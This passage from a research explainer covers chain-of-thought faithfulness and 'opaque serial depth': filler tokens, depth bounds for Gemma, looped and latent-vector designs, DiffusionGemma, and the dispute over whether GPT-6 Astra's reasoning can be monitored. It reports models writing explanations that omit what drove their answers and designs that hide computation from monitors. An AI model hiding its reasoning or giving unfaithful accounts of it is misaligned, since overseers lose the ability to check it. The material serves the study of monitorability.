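The middle row shows that copying attention patterns is not enough to cause the effect. The model usually relied on the written number when it processed the altered text with its normal attention patterns, but mostly stopped doing so when its attention was free to change. The edit therefore reduced the dependence it was supposed to measure. The experiment covers one step of one easy task, and Kang and colleagues report that most other steps showed the pattern less clearly.

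They conclude that the intervention changes the mechanism. A programmer might instead say that the weights stay the same, but the error sends the run down a branch that an ordinary run doesn't take, like an error handler. Zhang and colleagues' small models learned something similar when their training data contained wrong states. On either description, the edited run is evidence about how the model handles errors, but may be poor evidence about how it produced the original answer.

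Interpretability researchers have found related effects within single passes. Kang and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who found that when they disabled one component, others took over, which could make an important component look unnecessary. They also cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that changing a vector activated a pathway the model does not normally use, which made an unimportant vector appear to matter.

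On-policy resampling avoids inserting errors that the model would not make, but it works only where the model's samples vary. If a model writes 14 in 999 of 1,000 rollouts, resampling yields almost no examples of what happens after another number, and those few may come from runs that were already going wrong. To test that step, researchers still have to edit the text or the vectors and then check whether the model treats the edit as a mistake.

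## Computation that the written tokens do not carry

Editing a written number can show whether a model uses it, but not whether the model also does computation that it never writes down. The simplest test for such computation is to replace the chain of thought with filler, a meaningless string such as a row of dots. Because the filler contains no information, any improvement over answering immediately must come from the extra token positions.

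### Filler tokens

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had a language model write dots before answering, without special training for it, and the dots did not help. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on a problem called 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Models that wrote dots before answering solved cases that models without dots could not, but they learned to use the dots only from detailed and specific training examples. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), filler like this also improves some recent frontier models' results in mathematics when they answer without a chain of thought.

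3SUM suits dots because it splits into many independent checks. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, and for each pair the model has to check whether a third number brings the sum to zero. Each dot adds a position where the layers can check a pair. The last position then only has to detect whether any check succeeded.

Dots add positions but no layers, so the model can do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Only a written token can bring a result back to the first layer, and a token that is always a dot carries no result. The software could therefore process the whole row of dots at once, like part of the prompt.

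The limits on a single pass therefore still apply. If the number of dots grows no faster than a power of the input length, a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision stays within $\mathrm{TC}^0$. If theorists are right, this means it still cannot track the shuffled cups for inputs of every length. This also fits Amiri and colleagues' parity experiments, in which dots helped much less than written partial results.

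### Whether the written steps drive the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models solved multiple-choice examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the chain varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended on it less.

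A chain can fail one of these tests and pass the other. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the written steps may have led to the answer even though the text left out why the model wrote those steps. This happened in Macar and colleagues' experiment with hidden hints, where copying the written steps into a new prompt also carried over the hint's influence. Conversely, a model may give the same answer after every cut because the question is easy, and it could still need its written steps for a harder one.

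### Copying one vector from a chain of thought

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) looked for useful information in the vectors a model computes during a chain of thought, including chains that ended in a wrong answer. They ran two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for the answer alone. They then copied the residual stream vector of a single token from the step-by-step run into the same layer of the answer-only run, at the last prompt position, and let the model continue.

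| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when asked for the answer alone | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Success rate of single copied vectors, from worst to best layer | 18.2–32.7% | 24.4–35.3% |
| Problems on which at least one copied vector led to the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's chain of thought failed on about 200 problems, and on all but six of these, at least one vector from the failed chain led to the right answer. But the team tried the vectors for every token in about half the layers. For a chain of 200 tokens, that is more than 3,000 attempts, and the problem counted as a success if any one of them worked.

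The model's outputs after the change suggest a simpler explanation than a hidden solution. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when a copied vector made it write out a full set of steps, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a short final answer. Many vectors therefore seem to have helped by making the model work through the problem, which the prompt had told it not to do. Vectors from verbs did this most often, while those from numbers usually produced a bare answer. A model that solves 85% of these problems on its first attempt would probably solve most of the rest at least once in thousands of varied attempts.

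The content of the vectors mattered. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful ones with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still led to the right answer. This test did not measure how often at least one of 3,000 random vectors would succeed, which would be the fair comparison for the 99.5%. When the team limited the model to fewer than 25 further tokens, vectors from the last quarter of the chain worked best, but covering many problems required a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer. When the model could write more, one combination in the first quarter was enough for 71% to 80% of problems. The early vectors thus seem to contain a useful start on the problem more often than its solution.

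### Opaque serial depth

Experiments like these test what a particular model does. One can also calculate how much sequential work a model's design allows between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this amount the opaque serial depth.

They start from the depth of a Boolean circuit but let each wire carry a number instead of a bit. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a function $f$ is then

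$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ and $P$ is a path from an input to an output. The size of $C$ may grow only as a power of the network's number of parameters. Without this limit, a gigantic lookup table could replace a long calculation with a short one. For a whole run, the analyst marks certain points as readable and cuts every path there. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest piece that remains.

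Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build such a circuit from the network's own operations, splitting each operation that has many inputs into two-input gates. Adding four numbers then takes two rounds, $(a+b)+(c+d)$, and adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds.

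Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The first hidden layer needs no addition because it has only one input, and the output has no ReLU. The four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so they count once.

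The same method gives these bounds for the Gemma 3 models, with $T$ as the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Under these formulas, adding 1,000 filler dots to a 1,000-token prompt doubles $T$, which raises the bound for Gemma 3 4B by 10, from about 6,136 to 6,146. If the model instead writes 1,000 tokens that depend on one another, the whole chain can contain around six million sequential operations. But the opaque depth hardly changes, because a readable token interrupts the chain after every pass.

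The figures are upper bounds on what the design allows, and a trained model may use much less. They also depend on how carefully someone looks for a shallow circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds, and its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. They also applied it to a mixture-of-experts model, got 4,096, and concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. That comparison is weak because the model had only 28 layers and a text length of 512 tokens. Engels and colleagues later used the same program on Gemma 4 and found the opposite, with 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version and 13,750 for the larger ordinary one.

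### Designs with longer opaque paths

The designs differ by much more than these uncertainties. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of steps in the chain of thought.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Network with recurrent layers | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Chain of thought made of unreadable vectors | $L\, T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
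| Unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

If each model has 34 layers and runs for 1,000 steps, the longest opaque path in the transformer passes through 34 layers. In the recurrent network, the path has about 1,034 links, since each link goes either up a layer or on to the next token. In a model that passes vectors from the last layer back to the first, the path runs through 34,000 layers.

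All of this depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether a person, or a language model standing in for one, can answer questions about the computation from that point alone. They also suggest considering how the model was trained. A model that learned to imitate human text will probably use words in their usual sense, unless later training pushes it strongly away from doing so. They accept the argument from *State over Tokens* that a readable state does not explain the algorithm that produced it.

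Sheffield and colleagues, whose version first appeared on the Redwood Research blog in September 2026, made the training test more specific. They count a point as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining on material that people can understand gave its outputs their initial meaning.
- Later changes have not added other kinds of output, such as vectors or newly invented tokens.
- Developers have not directly changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

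Training must not send gradients back through these points either. Sheffield and colleagues also allow any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is then roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

For a model with 60 layers and vectors of length 4,096 processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the result is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Sheffield and colleagues found no result above 17,000 among open models that write a chain of thought.

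Developers can calculate this depth before they train a model because it depends only on the design and the training plan. But the calculation does not measure whether the trained model's text is intelligible. If ordinary reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought unintelligible, its tokens still count as readable, although they would fail a test based on questions. A low depth therefore limits how long the hidden calculations can be, but it does not make the written ones faithful.

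### Feeding vectors back

COCONUT, a design from 2024, uses the vector from the last layer directly as the next input during its chain of thought, instead of choosing a token. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 65,536 bits, compared with about 18 bits for a token, so each step can pass far more information to the next. Such a model could run a long algorithm without writing anything, but training may not teach it to do so.

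Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined CODI, a related design. A CODI model learns from two versions of each task. In one, it writes out the steps. In the other, it produces a fixed number of vectors, here six, and then the answer. Training pushes its internal vectors just before the answer to match those from the written version. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer model on a version of the polynomial task from the iteration-head experiments:

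$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the states are 7, 22 and 39. A model that works step by step has to compute the intermediate state, 22, before the answer.

On tasks with two updates, the model computed the intermediate state. Liang and Pan applied the model's final matrix to vectors inside the network to see which token each vector made most probable. The intermediate state's average probability ranged from 36% to 71% across the six thought vectors. Attention carried the last input straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate state.

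They also changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored vectors from the original run one position at a time. Restoring the vector at the marker that opens the thought phase brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first thought vector brought it to about 80% and the second to about 70%, and restoring later ones had no effect. The intermediate state was visible in all six vectors, but only the early ones affected the answer in this test.

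With three updates, the model formed both intermediate states. With four or more updates, only the last one or two intermediate states appeared, even in tasks with 31 updates. Giving the model up to 20 thought vectors did not produce a longer sequence of states. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and no intermediate state was visible in the long tasks.

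Liang and Pan attribute the difference to how much information each update erases. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so the next state no longer shows which of the two came before. Of the 49 possible inputs (1 to 49), 29 erase information this way. The answer then depends mostly on the last few inputs, and a model can often get it right without computing all the earlier states. Modulo 41, no input erases information, so this shortcut fails. Liang and Pan found the same pattern with arbitrary functions on a small set of states, which supports their explanation. The model was tiny and the tasks were artificial, but the results show that a model with room for a loop of vectors does not necessarily learn one.

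### Loops within a single token

Looped transformers rerun their layers within a single decoding step. Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes two open models that do this. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for the same depth as 44 ordinary layers, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

Such loops suit different problems from a written chain. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, describe a calculation as an acyclic graph of operations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of steps a written chain needs is proportional to the number of operations, while the number of loops is proportional to the graph's depth. Adding up 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only 10 rounds. A looped model can do all the additions in a round at once, whereas their written chain does them one at a time. The proof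 for loops assumes the model has enough memory to hold all the parallel results. They also show that a written chain with random sampling has an advantage when the task is to draw from many valid solutions, because their looped model is deterministic.

In a looped transformer, each loop normally has its own KV cache. At each token, the second loop reads what the second loop stored at earlier tokens, and its results can reach the first loop at a later token only through the written tokens. The opaque depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, however long the text is.

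A shared cache can remove that limit. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has space for only five sets of keys and values, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The next token's first loop then reads results from the previous token's sixth loop, and the computation can continue to the new token's sixth loop and be passed on again. Each token adds five loops, so a path through 1,000 tokens can run through about 5,000 loops instead of ten, even if the tokens in between are all dots. The creators of Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, proposed this kind of sharing to save memory, and Sheffield and colleagues confirm that it makes the opaque depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

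Raschka reports that the Nanbeige team tried sharing the cache between their model's two loops, which halved the memory but gave worse results, so they released the version with separate caches.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model based on Gemma 4, is harder to classify. It fills a block of text with random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and one extra vector per position. The vector averages the embeddings of all vocabulary tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it can represent several candidate tokens at once.

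If the extra vectors count as unreadable, Engels and colleagues get a depth bound of 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times as high. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the higher figure to about a third.)

To decide between the two, the team restricted the information in the vectors to the eight most probable tokens at each position, or to those with a probability above 3%. Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on mathematics, science and programming tests. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or one nearby, even in the earliest steps. With the top eight, many candidates in late steps had no clear connection to the final text, probably because one token already had nearly all the probability and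 the other seven were noise.

This is good evidence that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the wording. Sheffield and colleagues still count them as opaque, because their definition rules out any vector added to the original output. They also doubt that methods for reading such vectors will work as well on larger models. The two groups therefore disagree about what should count as readable, not about how DiffusionGemma works.

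DiffusionGemma's final text can also leave out how the model arrived at it. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever the last digit of a number was 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". In another case, the model had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. It first wrote 9, filled in the reasoning below, and then changed the 9 to 8, which is correct.

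DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of whether a monitor can infer facts about a model's reasoning from its output. This may be partly because the test answers were many blocks long, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks in order, basing each on the finished text of the previous ones.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that the ability to monitor chains of thought was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

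OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka also thinks looping alone does not hide a chain of thought, because it adds calculations between tokens just as extra layers do.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) treats the statement as reassuring and guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. The post also collects objections. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Sheffield and colleagues' paper, noted that the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI currently keeps low but could easily raise. Geoffrey Irving reported that, according to experts on circuit complexity, a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, so a depth in the hundreds would offer little assurance. The post also mentions an estimate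 that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought, though with little confidence in the exact figure.

Pachocki's statement excludes a shared cache that lets the depth grow over a whole run if he meant the longest opaque path in a run, but not if he meant the depth of a single decoding step.

One forum user tested how well models could calculate without written reasoning by giving them a long list of small calculations on four variables, such as `b = b - d`, and asking for one final value. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle lists about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could handle, and seven times as long as those GPT-4 could. The user said that this proved nothing by itself, and later found that Astra could sometimes predict the result by statistical tricks without doing every step. New versions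 of the test made such tricks harder by using only swaps or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

In the replies, one reader found the jump striking but thought a shared cache would make OpenAI's public statements close to lies. Another attributed the difference from a similar test with far fewer steps to the order of the calculations in the text.

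Several designs could produce the ability that the benchmark measures. A model can shorten a list of swaps by combining them in pairs, as in the cups problem, so better training could raise the score without more layers. The prompt also contained a short placeholder after every calculation, which gave the model more positions at which to compute. If the estimate of 1.3 applied to this test, a fourfold gain would take only about 1.7 times as many layers, which is within Pachocki's factor of two.

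Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. They say its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. They think greater depth may be one cause, but say the evidence is inconclusive. To settle the dispute, OpenAI would have to publish the number of layers and loops, the rule for sharing the cache, and the longest opaque path over a complete run.
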